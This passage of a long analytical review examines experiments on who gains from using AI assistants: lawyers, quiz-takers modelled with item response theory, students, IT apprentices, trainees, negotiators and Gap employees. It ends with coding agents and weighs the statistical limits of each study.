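A possible explanation is that a senior lawyer can compare each suggestion with a well-developed standard and learn from the differences, while a junior accepts a good draft without seeing why it is good. Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

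This contrast is based on only 91 lawyers who finished the correction task. Just 24 of them were juniors, including seven in the control group. If scores vary about as much in every group, the margin of error is roughly 0.5 standard deviations for the seniors' improvement and 0.9 for the juniors'. Adjusting for firm or earlier scores could narrow these margins, but the trial still can't rule out that juniors learned as much as seniors did. The public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants.

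Dropouts are less of a worry because the groups had similar dropout rates, about a third each. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that Google funded the trial and the participating firms did patent work for the company. That might be a reason to doubt a flattering result about the tool, but the finding on juniors isn't flattering.

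### A larger gain or only a higher level?

People who know the subject usually do better with AI, but they don't necessarily gain more from it. The table shows performance and gain separately for the comparisons that come closest to measuring subject knowledge.

| Task | Who knew more | Their level with AI | Their gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an article | Web analysts, compared with technologists | About the same | Smaller |
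| Writing an article | Marketers, compared with technologists | Higher | Probably larger |
| Coding | Coders, compared with non-coders | Higher | About the same |
| Statistics | Coders, compared with non-coders | Higher | Smaller |
| Prediction | Coders, compared with non-coders | Higher | Perhaps larger |

People who knew more did better with AI in four of the five comparisons, but writing was the only task where they probably gained more from it than people who knew less. Their larger gain on the prediction task could be chance. In the patent trial, the more experienced people also gained less.

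Other results also give reason to doubt that experts gain more from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most experienced support agents hardly improved, and the strongest of the three bank analysts had no measurable gain in accuracy. Ceiling effects could explain some of this, but they can't explain why consultants in the brand case got worse at familiar work, or why people who handled data for a living retrieved fewer correct values with AI than with a spreadsheet in the Irish data task. However, *Who the Agent Rewards* puts studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, in a separate group where expertise is more of an advantage.

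Olga Pirog, who led data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers knew what good content looked like but had no practice in producing it. That combination may explain why they did so well at writing with AI, and why subject knowledge can increase what people gain from it. Knowing a subject helps a person both produce answers and judge them. AI has less to add when that knowledge mostly helps with producing answers, and more when it mostly helps with judging them, because AI can then produce the answers.

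As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI draft is good enough half the time and people always accept a good draft. If they notice that a draft is bad, they write their own version, with the same chance of success as they would have working alone.

| | Succeeds alone | Notices a bad draft | Succeeds with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant outsider | 40% | 10% | 52% | +12 points |
| Near outsider | 40% | 90% | 68% | +28 points |
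| Expert | 80% | 90% | 86% | +6 points |

The near outsider's 68%, for example, is the 50% of drafts that are good plus the 18% (50% × 90% × 40%) that are bad but that this person catches and replaces successfully. The two outsiders are equally good alone, as IG's marketers and technologists were at planning, but the one who can recognise a bad draft gains more than twice as much from AI. The expert gets the best results but gains the least.

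The expert's gain also depends on noticing bad drafts. An expert who hurries and notices only half of them succeeds 70% of the time with AI, ten percentage points less than when working alone. Something like this may have happened to the consultants on the brand case, who knew enough to solve it but finished several minutes sooner with GPT-4.

For work like the bank task, this suggests that the analyst who gains most may be one who knows what counts as financed emissions but is slow to find the right page among 2,000. A specialist who already knows where banks report them has less to gain. The four experiments are consistent with this, but none measured the ability to judge an answer separately from the ability to produce one.

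## Do skilled AI users gain more?

Of the three bank analysts, B scored highest on the AI quiz and gained the most accuracy, but B also had the most room to improve. Separating these two explanations requires many more people and a way to measure skill with AI separately from solo performance. Three research teams reported larger studies in 2026. One inferred people's skill from their answers, and the other two relied mainly on self-reports.

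### One ability for working alone, another for working with AI

Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions from ChatBench, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman published in 2025. The 667 participants each answered three questions alone and then nine with AI, and earned ten cents per right answer. They were randomly assigned to use either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

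People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and using Llama raised it by 16. So even Llama, which did worse than the average person, made people more accurate, and the 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people used them.

To find out who gained, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, which test designers use to score people who have answered different questions. The chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

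*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. The units are log-odds, as in the model with both traits above.

Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities and each question two difficulties.

| | Ability | Difficulty |
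|---|---|---|
| Working alone | θ | β |
| Working with AI | κ | β + γ |

The term γ is the change in a question's difficulty when people have AI. A person's boost, κ − θ, is their gain in log-odds. Someone with θ = −1 and κ = 1 has a boost of 2, so on a question whose difficulty is 0 with or without AI, their chance of answering correctly rises from 27% to 73%.

Three solo answers are too few to estimate one person's ability well, so the model uses other people's answers to judge how hard each question is. About five people answered each question alone and about fifteen with AI, which is enough for a rough estimate of its difficulty. Two right answers out of three therefore count for more on hard questions than on easy ones. The model also pulls every person's estimate towards the average, which reduces the effect of a lucky run.

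Riedl and Weidmann's model gives each person two abilities, one for answering questions alone and one for answering them with AI. They compared it with a simpler model that gives each person a single ability for both. The two-ability model was better at predicting answers left out of the fitting, by about five standard errors. So the people who are good at answering questions alone are not exactly the same people who are good at answering them with AI.

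### How AI can level one skill and reward another

People differed less in ability when working with AI than when working alone. The standard deviation of ability fell by 35%, from 1.18 for solo work to 0.76 for work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann describe the 59% fall in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58, as the shrinking of the skill gap. Variance is in squared units, so the standard deviation is closer to what most people mean by a gap.

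They also used a fitted model to simulate the same person answering the same question alone and with AI. The percentages below are calculated from how often the simulated answers switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Solo ability | Right alone | Right with GPT-4o | Gain | Right with Llama | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 76% | +35 points | 68% | +27 points |
| Middle | 51% | 76% | +25 points | 69% | +18 points |
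| High | 67% | 81% | +14 points | 74% | +7 points |

With GPT-4o, all three groups got right about 70% of the questions they would have got wrong alone, and got wrong about 15% of those they would have got right. The weakest group gained most simply because it had more wrong answers to correct. If the same rates held for even stronger people, anyone who scored above about 82% alone would do worse with GPT-4o. However, none of the 667 participants had an expected loss clearly larger than chance would produce.

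Riedl and Weidmann used a second model to examine what happened to the value of solo ability. They added how often each AI model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts on its own. They also split each person's ability with AI into the part predicted by solo ability and the remainder, which they call collaboration skill.

One unit of solo ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a right answer when a person works alone. With AI, it added only 0.46 (plausible range 0.24 to 0.77), which is the basis for saying that AI halves the benefit of solo ability. The two-ability model's figures imply a smaller increase of about 0.22 (the correlation of 0.34, times 0.76, divided by 1.18), so the remaining benefit may be less than half.

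Collaboration skill had a large effect on accuracy with AI. An increase of one standard deviation added 0.65 to the log-odds of a right answer. For example, someone with average collaboration skill might get 50% of a set of questions right alone and 73% right with AI. Someone with the same solo score would get about 84% right with AI if their collaboration skill were one standard deviation above average, a gain of 34 points, and about 59% if it were one standard deviation below, a gain of 9 points.

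AI can narrow the differences in performance that come from solo ability while creating new ones between analysts who were equal before but differ in their skill with AI. Whether the gaps in an office narrow or widen overall depends on whether solo ability or skill with AI varies more among its staff.

Collaboration skill also helped more on questions that the AI was good at. The benefit of an extra standard deviation of skill was 0.65 on average, but about 1.1 on questions that were a standard deviation easier than usual for GPT-4o and about 0.2 on questions that were a standard deviation harder. The benefit of solo ability did not change with the AI's accuracy. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that better AI models will make collaboration skill more valuable.

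That conclusion is less certain than the others. Adding these interactions improved the model's predictions by only a little more than one standard error, and the plausible range for the difference between the two skills extends down to zero. The gains are also measured in log-odds. When GPT-4o nearly always answers a question correctly, most users will be right anyway, so a large difference in log-odds may mean a difference of two or three percentage points in accuracy.

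### Is it skill, or willingness to accept the answer?

Collaboration skill is whatever makes some people score better with AI than their solo answers predict, and it could be just a tendency to accept the AI's suggestions. People who accept every suggestion will do well on questions the AI gets right and badly on questions it gets wrong. They would appear to have a skill that helps most where the AI is accurate, which is the pattern Riedl and Weidmann found.

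They tested this possibility with an older dataset by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged whether reviews were positive or solved logic puzzles. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't chat with it. People who saw the AI's answer did 6 to 25 points better than solo workers on the items the AI got right, and 11 to 14 points worse on those it got wrong. They did worse than solo workers on every one of the 23 items the AI got wrong. On two of the three tasks, people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgement was, so a person's accuracy with AI partly reflected how trusting they were and how often the AI was right.

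In the chat data, by contrast, people improved even on questions that the AI usually failed, by 0.80 in log-odds compared with 1.40 on questions it could solve. Those who gained more on one kind of question also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas pure copying should have helped only on the questions the AI could solve. However, the questions it "usually failed" include any that it got right in up to half of its attempts, so some of the improvement on them could still come from copying a correct answer.

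Better evidence comes from the participants who had to answer each question before they could consult the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. In those cases, the share of right first answers that people kept plus the share of right AI answers that they adopted came to 1.47. The total would have been 1 if people had kept or switched answers without any idea who was right, whatever their general level of trust. People therefore had some sense of when to trust the AI, but this average does not show that those with the highest collaboration skill were best at judging this.

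With GPT-4o, people went from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions. Questions that GPT-4o usually gets right by itself accounted for 5.6 of those 8.6 percentage points. The mistakes on these questions must have come from how the person asked, how the AI responded in that chat, or what the person made of the response.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for a measure of skill other than test scores. They had GPT-4.1 rate each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what someone else knows and wants. Users scored higher if they explained what they already knew, asked the AI to justify an answer or suggested that it might be wrong. They scored lower if they wrote "answer this question" without saying which question.

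The rating predicted performance with AI (an extra 0.65 in log-odds per point, with a range of 0.02 to 1.26) but did not clearly predict performance without AI. It also predicted how the quality of the AI's replies varied from one question to the next within the same person's work, which a fixed trait such as years of experience can't explain. But the rating was only weakly correlated with collaboration skill (0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The range also includes zero if the researchers assume less in advance about the likely size of the effect.

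The rating is not fully independent of the results, because it is based on the same messages that produced the AI's replies, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies too. Individual human raters barely agreed with one another about the messages, although averages over several raters were consistent. There is weak evidence that people who think about what the AI needs to know get more out of it, but there is not yet a usable test for identifying them.

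### How far the two-ability result reaches

The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI is the estimate most likely to change. With three solo questions per person, the typical uncertainty about someone's solo ability was larger than the variation between people. Among a subset of participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 instead of 0.34. A correlation of 0.34 means solo ability predicts 12% of the variation in ability with AI, and 0.64 means it predicts 41%. The higher figure is more trustworthy because it uses more solo data per person.

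Even two rounds of solo work don't give identical rankings. In the same subset, ability in the first solo round correlated 0.82 with ability in the second. The drop from 0.82 to 0.64 is therefore a fairer estimate of how much changes with AI than the drop from 1 to 0.34, and the plausible ranges around 0.82 and 0.64 overlap. A two-ability model still beat a one-ability model in this subset by nearly three standard errors, so the distinction between the two abilities is probably real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

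The other checks were less concerning. In the main data, people always worked alone before using AI, which if anything made AI's benefit look slightly smaller. Changing the model's starting assumptions in five ways barely affected the spread of boosts. The researchers also tested whether some people gain especially on hard questions, as Botti and colleagues had suspected from A's and B's results in the bank task. They found no sign of this, though their method would have detected an effect about a sixth as large as the ordinary variation in boosts.

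This evidence doesn't show how the result carries over to analysts. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came with answer options, and users could paste each one whole into the chat. Those who rewrote the question heavily tended to get worse replies. An analyst working through a bank's reports can't paste in the problem, because part of the job is finding which passages matter. Such work may offer more ways to use AI well and more ways for subject knowledge to help.

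Easy multiple-choice questions may also become a poor test of skill as models improve, because the AI can answer more of them without a skilled user. Riedl and Weidmann expect skill to bring larger gains with better models, particularly across varied tasks. That is plausible for open-ended work, where people still have to decide what to ask for, but it's hard to see how it could hold on a test the AI can pass alone.

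### Students who taught themselves with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan tested several possible moderators against one another. They had 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, spend at least three hours a day on three days studying how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model.

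Everyone took a 15-question test beforehand and a 28-question exam at the end, and could bring one page of notes to the exam. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 on the exam, and the other group averaged 0.48. This is a gain in learning, which isn't the same as the gain from using AI during a task.

To see who benefited most, Anand and Idan tested whether the effect of ChatGPT varied with each trait.

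| Trait | Did the benefit of ChatGPT vary with it? |
|---|---|
| University grades | No sign of it (*p* = 0.59) |
| Score on the first test | No clear sign of it (*p* = 0.2) |
| AI interaction competence | Yes, larger for the more competent (*p* < 0.05) |

AI interaction competence here means the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the replies, and refine both over several rounds. A further test suggested that students who knew little at the start gained the most from ChatGPT if they had this competence, and much less if they didn't.

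It is unclear how they measured this competence. They list it among the self-ratings in the pre-experiment survey, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and that nobody rated themselves on it. To test whether ChatGPT helped competent students more, they also needed a competence score for the students who had no ChatGPT during the study. The self-rating is the only such score they describe, so it is safest to assume the result is about students who considered themselves good with AI.

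The choice of topic also makes it hard to separate knowing the subject from knowing the tool, because the students were learning about language models. Some items on the first test covered things that regular users pick up, such as what a "hallucination" is, and competence correlated 0.46 with the test score. With this much overlap and about 150 people finishing, a *p* of 0.2 for one trait and a *p* below 0.05 for the other don't show that only one matters. Anand and Idan report no size for either effect, so readers can't compare them directly.

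Dropouts add to the uncertainty, since 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and only 9 left the group with it. If keen AI users were especially likely to quit when they couldn't use ChatGPT, those who stayed would not be a fair comparison for those who had it. The benefit for competent users could then look larger or smaller than it was.

Anand and Idan also tried different kinds of help for novices, the students who got fewer than 8 of the first 15 questions right. They randomly assigned novices in the ChatGPT group to one of four versions.

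| Help for novices with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A roadmap of the essential topics, in a suggested order | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| An extra hour of study a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Permission to study together | No result reported | |

The roadmap raised the average by 7 points, a borderline statistically significant gain, and fewer novices fell far behind. It helped those with low AI competence most, though that result is also borderline. The extra hour had no measurable effect.

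The roadmap listed what there was to know about the subject, which is the most basic form of domain knowledge, and gave no advice on prompting. If that made up for weak AI skills, the less competent students may have struggled partly because they didn't know what to ask. Anand and Idan similarly suggest that users may need some grounding in a subject before they can question a chatbot about it. So their experiment gives less support than it first appears to for the view that AI skill matters and subject knowledge doesn't.

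### IT apprentices and their self-rated AI literacy

The largest of the three studies, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, tested AI on realistic work in the participants' own field. The participants were 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools, some training to develop applications and others to run computer systems. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT accounts, and the rest worked without the internet, as apprentices do in their exams.

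All the apprentices first did a short baseline task without AI. They then worked on one task from their curriculum and two harder ones that went beyond it. The harder tasks resembled the work of a newly hired software or network engineer, such as developing an algorithm to forecast purchases or planning a move to cloud computing. The researchers measured the share of available points each person earned.

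ChatGPT raised the apprentices' scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. The gain was 26 to 31 points on tasks beyond the curriculum and largest on the task they had trained for, though in this trial AI tended to help more on tasks where the control group did worse. Apprentices with ChatGPT were more likely to submit an answer, which explains part of the gain. Among apprentices who submitted one, those with ChatGPT also scored higher than the control group.

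Apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more from AI, while earlier schooling made no systematic difference. The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (Brosch and colleagues, 2025), lists two planned comparisons, one by AI literacy and the other by education and ability. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have found the pattern by trying many splits until one showed a difference.

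Apprentices rated, for example, whether they could write helpful prompts, spot errors in the AI's answers and use AI for their own goals at work and in their studies, according to *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte* (2026), a press release from BIBB, the German vocational-training institute that took part in the trial. The link between self-ratings and gains came mainly from questions like these about using AI, and much less from questions about understanding how it works.

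This split is the most convincing evidence so far that people who are good with AI gain more from it. The sample was large, the researchers planned the comparison in advance, and the apprentices were doing the kind of work they would soon be paid for. The comparison also measures gains properly if the apprentices rated their AI literacy before they used ChatGPT. In that case, access to ChatGPT was random within each half, so any general advantage of the more AI-literate half would also raise its control group's scores and cancel out when the researchers subtract those scores from the ChatGPT group's.

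However, it is unclear whether apprentices rated their AI literacy before or after the tasks. *New Technologies and Productivity* lists a short demographic questionnaire before the tasks and a longer one after them, but doesn't show which one covered AI literacy. If the ratings came last, apprentices who had just done well with ChatGPT may have rated themselves higher, which would exaggerate the difference between the halves.

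### What the measures of skill might really capture

The larger gains can't be attributed to AI literacy, because only access to ChatGPT was assigned at random. The apprentices who rated their AI literacy highly may differ from the others in many ways. General ability is the most obvious possible difference, but it is a poor explanation for the gains. If it were responsible, apprentices with more schooling and Texas students with higher grades should have gained more, and neither group did.

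Interest in AI is a better candidate. According to BIBB, 84% of the apprentices used AI at vocational school, but only 16% said the school taught them how. So most of those who felt skilled had probably taught themselves, at work or at home, and people who do that tend to like the technology. Someone who enjoys using ChatGPT may put more effort into a task when they have it and less when they don't, and either would increase the measured gain.

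Among the Texas students, though, preferring to study with a language model was only weakly correlated (0.26) with competence in using one. Some preferred it but had low competence, and others were competent but would rather learn from lectures and classmates.

Confidence could also increase the gains from AI without any skill. The apprentices had limited time, and many without AI handed in nothing on the hardest tasks. An apprentice who is confident that ChatGPT will help will start earlier and keep trying longer. On a test where a blank page earns no points, this alone could produce larger gains. The same confidence might lead to worse results in work like the brand case that BCG's consultants got wrong, where the AI tended to mislead people.

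This worry is more serious because self-ratings correlate only weakly with tested skill, at .24 or less in earlier studies. The average self-rating in the upper half of a group is about 1.6 standard deviations above that in the lower half. If the correlation for the apprentices is .2, the two halves would differ in tested skill by only about a third of a standard deviation, and skill would need a very large effect on gains to produce the result alone. Either skill matters a great deal, or the self-rating captures something else that also helps people use AI, or these questions about everyday use measure skill better than earlier self-ratings did. The last is quite possible, because the questions asked about concrete abilities.

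How often people use AI is no better a guide, since frequent users may also be the more interested people. Interest could also explain why people with more experience of generative AI did better with the tool in the Irish data task.

The three studies therefore have different weaknesses. The students rated themselves before the task, so the results couldn't influence their ratings, but those ratings may reflect enthusiasm, as may the apprentices'. Riedl and Weidmann's measure isn't distorted by self-flattery, but it doesn't distinguish skill from trust in a tool that is usually right. All three studies point towards larger gains for people who are good with AI, which makes it more likely that skill plays some part. Experiments that train randomly chosen people to use AI and then measure whether their gain goes up could show how large that part is.

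## Can training or tool design raise the gain?

Skilled users may gain more only because they are more enthusiastic about AI. If researchers randomly assign people to receive training or not, the two groups will have similar levels of enthusiasm on average, so any later difference in results must come from the training or from chance. Researchers can test a new interface or a set of working instructions the same way.

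When trained and untrained people both use AI, the difference in their results shows how much the training changed the gain, provided the training would not also have helped people working without AI. A prompting lesson that includes hints on structuring an answer might help them too, and detecting this requires a group that gets the lesson but no AI. Training can also raise the average gain without making anyone more skilled, by persuading more people to use the tool.

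### Ten minutes of training

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting legal issues. They randomly assigned the students to work without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with the same access after about ten minutes of training.

Among students with access to the model, 41% of those who received training used it, compared with 26% of those who did not. The trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher (*p* = 0.027), about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not raise grades.

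Chen and Bao estimate that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, though their estimates are imprecise. Wider use alone is unlikely to explain the full improvement of 0.27 grade points. If the extra 15 users in every 100 students produced all of it, each must have gained 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, nearly two letter grades. Either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or the 0.27 is partly due to chance.

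Support over a longer period may also help, but the evidence is weaker. *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) studied 91 people who received paid AI tools for one or two months. A random subset also got examples from peers, office hours and personal help. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, 88% of those with extra support reported positive effects, against 62% of the rest. These are participants' own opinions, and those who had personal help may have answered more generously.

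Training can also make people feel more skilled without reliably improving their work. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024), journalists who took a prompting course felt more expert but found the AI less helpful, and the effect on their accuracy depended on how hard the task was. Results were also mixed for BCG's consultants, whose prompting overview seems to have made their work worse on the case that GPT-4 got wrong.

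### Teaching intelligence analysts to judge AI images

Kamali and colleagues tested training in a trial with 32 US intelligence analysts, whose job is to judge evidence. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real photographs or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute lesson, and then judged 40 more. The researchers collected 2,544 judgments in total.

In the lesson, an expert showed 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointing out five kinds of flaw:

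- impossible anatomy, such as malformed hands
- waxy or overly cinematic textures
- objects that could not work, or garbled lettering
- shadows and reflections that break the laws of physics
- scenes that make no cultural or historical sense

The expert also warned against relying on any single clue, since real photographs have oddities of their own.

Kamali and colleagues report a 9-point gain from training, but they got that figure by subtracting one group's change from the other's. The correct figure is about 5.5 points. The same error led them to credit most of the gain to real photographs that analysts had previously mistaken for fakes. Averaging the two groups' changes gives a different result.

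| | Correct before | Correct after | Change | Change reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64% | 67% | +3 points | +14 points |
| AI-generated images | 77.5% | 85.5% | +8 points | +4 points |
| All images | 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 points | +9 points |

So the analysts improved mainly at catching AI-generated images, where the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The 3-point change on real photographs has a margin of about 7 points, so it may be due to chance. This pattern fits a separate analysis in the paper, which does average the two groups and shows that analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart and perhaps slightly readier to call an image AI-generated. The reported 40-point improvement on portraits comes from the same subtraction and is just as unreliable.

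Even the 5.5 points may be partly due to practice. The researchers randomised the order of the image sets, but every analyst had the lesson, so there was no untrained group to show the effect of a second round alone.

Intelligence analysts did not start visibly ahead of members of the public, who had scored about as well on a larger pool of the same images. Experience in digital forensics did seem to matter. Analysts with none started at 63% and improved by 9 points, while those with more than a year started at 74% and improved by 2. Frequent users of generative AI improved by 7 points and rare users by 3. Each group had only about ten people. Regression to the mean could explain why analysts without forensics experience improved most, but not why rare AI users, who also started lowest, improved least.

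All of this is indirect evidence for document research. The analysts had no AI assistant, so the trial measured how well they judged AI output rather than how much they gained from using AI. The closest step in the bank task is verification, where errors can be harder to see. A fake photograph may show a sixth finger, but a wrong figure for a bank's lending to one industry looks like a right one. To catch it, the analyst has to know roughly what to expect or open the report. Kamali and colleagues also tested only immediate improvement, so the benefit may not last.

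### Building a professional's questions into the tool

A designer can put the questions on the screen instead of teaching people what to ask. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested this with 800 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They were not professional negotiators, and nearly half had no negotiating experience.

Each person had 15 minutes to prepare to negotiate for a fictional charity that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp, where a local militia member controlled access. The case had 15 documents, about 7,000 words in all, some with conflicting claims. Participants then lost access to the documents and the AI, but kept their notes and chat transcripts while they answered questions about each side's aims, limits and possible compromises.

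The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One had only the documents and a notepad. Another also had a chatbot that could draw on all 15 documents. The other two had the chatbot and a worksheet from a framework that humanitarian negotiators use, with spaces for each side's positions and interests, common ground, conflicts and possible deals. In the prefilled version, the AI had completed the worksheet before the person began. In the co-evolving version, the AI filled in an empty worksheet from the person's conversation with the chatbot.

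Two experienced negotiators wrote a checklist of what good answers should contain, and a language model checked people's answers against it. "Coverage" is the average percentage of the checklist that a person's answers included.

| | No AI | Chatbot | Prefilled | Co-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Coverage | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of risks to the proposed deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
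| Risks named that fitted the person's own deal | 88.3% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| Used the assistant at least once | n/a | 81.9% | 62.6% | 90.8% |
| Mental effort, 1 to 7 | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Felt the work was their own, 1 to 7 | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

On average, the three AI groups covered 3.7 points more than the group without AI, and the two worksheet groups covered 2.4 points more than the chatbot group. Both differences were statistically significant but small. About three-quarters of the worksheets' advantage came from the co-evolving version, which beat the chatbot by 4.2 points, while the prefilled version beat it by only 1.0. The difference between the two versions was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

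Dropouts weaken the comparison with the chatbot. About 55% of the people assigned to the chatbot finished the study, against 45% of those assigned to the co-evolving version. In the worst case, the additional dropouts were all the weakest people, and their absence alone would raise the co-evolving group's average by roughly 4 points, enough to account for its whole lead over the chatbot. The same worst case would account for only about 2 of the 6.5 points by which the co-evolving version beat working without AI.

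The worksheet changed what people asked. Of those who used the plain chatbot, 79% asked it to summarise or explain passages and only 30% asked it to compare the two sides. With the co-evolving worksheet, 49% asked for help with reading and 62% asked for a comparison. People who asked more kinds of analytical question covered more of the checklist, but this may be because more able people ask better questions.

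In effect, the worksheet supplied some of the domain knowledge that newcomers lack by showing which questions matter. It had no space for the risks of a proposed deal, one of the areas where nobody improved. It also didn't make people more careful, as only 11% of those who used an assistant ever asked it to check, defend or correct a claim. A similar worksheet for the bank task could remind analysts to ask which emissions a figure covers, but they would still have to find the answer in the document.

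### Analysis Group's trial on literature reviews

The trial that most closely matches the bank task has no published figures. Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm, is running it with Timothy DeStefano of Georgetown University. Analysis Group (2025) announced in December that it had randomly assigned employees to use AI tools either on their own or with structured guidance and training. The task is systematic literature review, which involves collecting the same facts from many published studies.

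In Analysis Group's *From Tool Access to Workflow Advantage*, DeStefano describes the task as extracting specific information from articles on clinical studies. Some items, such as a study's name, are easy to find. Others require calculating a value from a graph, or knowing the field well enough to interpret the criteria for including patients. The trial could therefore show whether guidance helps equally with finding facts and interpreting them.

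DeStefano explains that such guidance can divide the task into steps for the AI and steps for the person, provide templates for prompts and answers, and list the checks to make before accepting a result. It can also set rules for when to run the AI again and when to ask a specialist. If the guided group does better, the trial may not show which of these parts caused the improvement, or whether the accompanying training did.

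The only results so far are the impressions of participants in the pilot, who said that the guidance improved their work and let them spend less effort on extraction and more on reviewing and reconciling answers. Analysis Group calls the early findings promising, but has published no accuracy scores, times or number of participants. It plans to include more people, follow them for longer and publish a paper. The firm's description leaves open whether any group works without AI. If none does, the trial can show how guidance changes results with AI, but not how much analysts gain from AI.

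### Who benefits from structure, and who pays for it

In the negotiation experiment, AI removed the advantage of experience, with or without a worksheet. Among people working without AI, coverage was 2.6 points higher for each step up a four-level scale of negotiating experience. In the AI groups, the relationship was flat or slightly negative, at −1.0 points per step with the chatbot and −2.2 or −2.3 with a worksheet. The worksheets may have narrowed the gap slightly more than the chatbot did, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

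The worksheets didn't make people's results more alike. The standard deviation of coverage was 14.4 points without AI, 12.9 with the chatbot, 14.3 with the prefilled worksheet and 16.9 with the co-evolving one, which also had the highest average. A plausible reason for the wider spread is that how much the co-evolving worksheet contained depended on the conversation, so people who kept asking questions got much more from it than people who stopped early. The roadmap that Anand and Idan gave to novices narrowed the spread of exam scores, perhaps because everyone received the same complete list, although the prefilled worksheet was also complete and identical for everyone and its scores were about as spread out as those of people without AI.

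Experienced people may have done worse with AI than without it. The average gain from AI was 3.7 points, and it shrank by 4.3 points with each step of experience. If that pattern holds to the top of the scale, people who negotiate often in their jobs covered a few points less with AI. This estimate is tentative because it extrapolates from a straight line fitted mostly to people with little experience. One possible cause is that people who know what to look for do better spending 15 minutes on the documents than on the AI's account of them. Extra reading could also explain why the prefilled version felt like more work than the co-evolving one.

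Compulsory steps can have much bigger drawbacks. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Working in pairs, they had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript of the conversation.

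Each group had 97 pairs, and 93 of the pairs working freely handed in a plan, compared with only 71 of those following the steps. The plans from pairs following the steps also scored lower, averaging 10.7 out of 22 against 15.6 for the free pairs. Technical problems explain some of this, since over a third of the pairs who reported how they had worked could not connect with each other. The free pairs also worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the language model that graded the plans favoured longer ones. These problems make the size of the loss uncertain, although afternoon tiredness alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The researchers, who all work for Microsoft, also point out that Copilot lacked the employees' knowledge of the company when it drafted the plans.

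Each employee then worked alone on a second task. Beforehand, those who had followed the compulsory steps were trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the others got ordinary training in Copilot's features. Average scores were about the same, but 77% of the "thought partner" documents received full marks, against 62% of the others. That comparison leaves out everyone who handed in nothing, which was 55% of the first group and 37% of the second. Among everyone assigned to each kind of training, 35% of the "thought partner" group and 39% of the other group got full marks. Farach and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on people's experience with AI.

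## What changes when AI does the whole analysis?

Gap's employees used Copilot to draft a one-page plan, but an AI agent can do much more of a job. Given a dataset and a question, it plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, fixes the errors, interprets the output and drafts the report. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People typically sent about four messages per session, and each message set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026. In figures that Anthropic published in May 2026, 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

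Analysts in the bank task asked one question at a time and could, in principle, check each reply against a page of a report. An analyst who directs an agent gets a finished result that may depend on hundreds of lines of code they haven't read. Their own work shifts to framing (deciding what the question is and what would count as an answer) and verification. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

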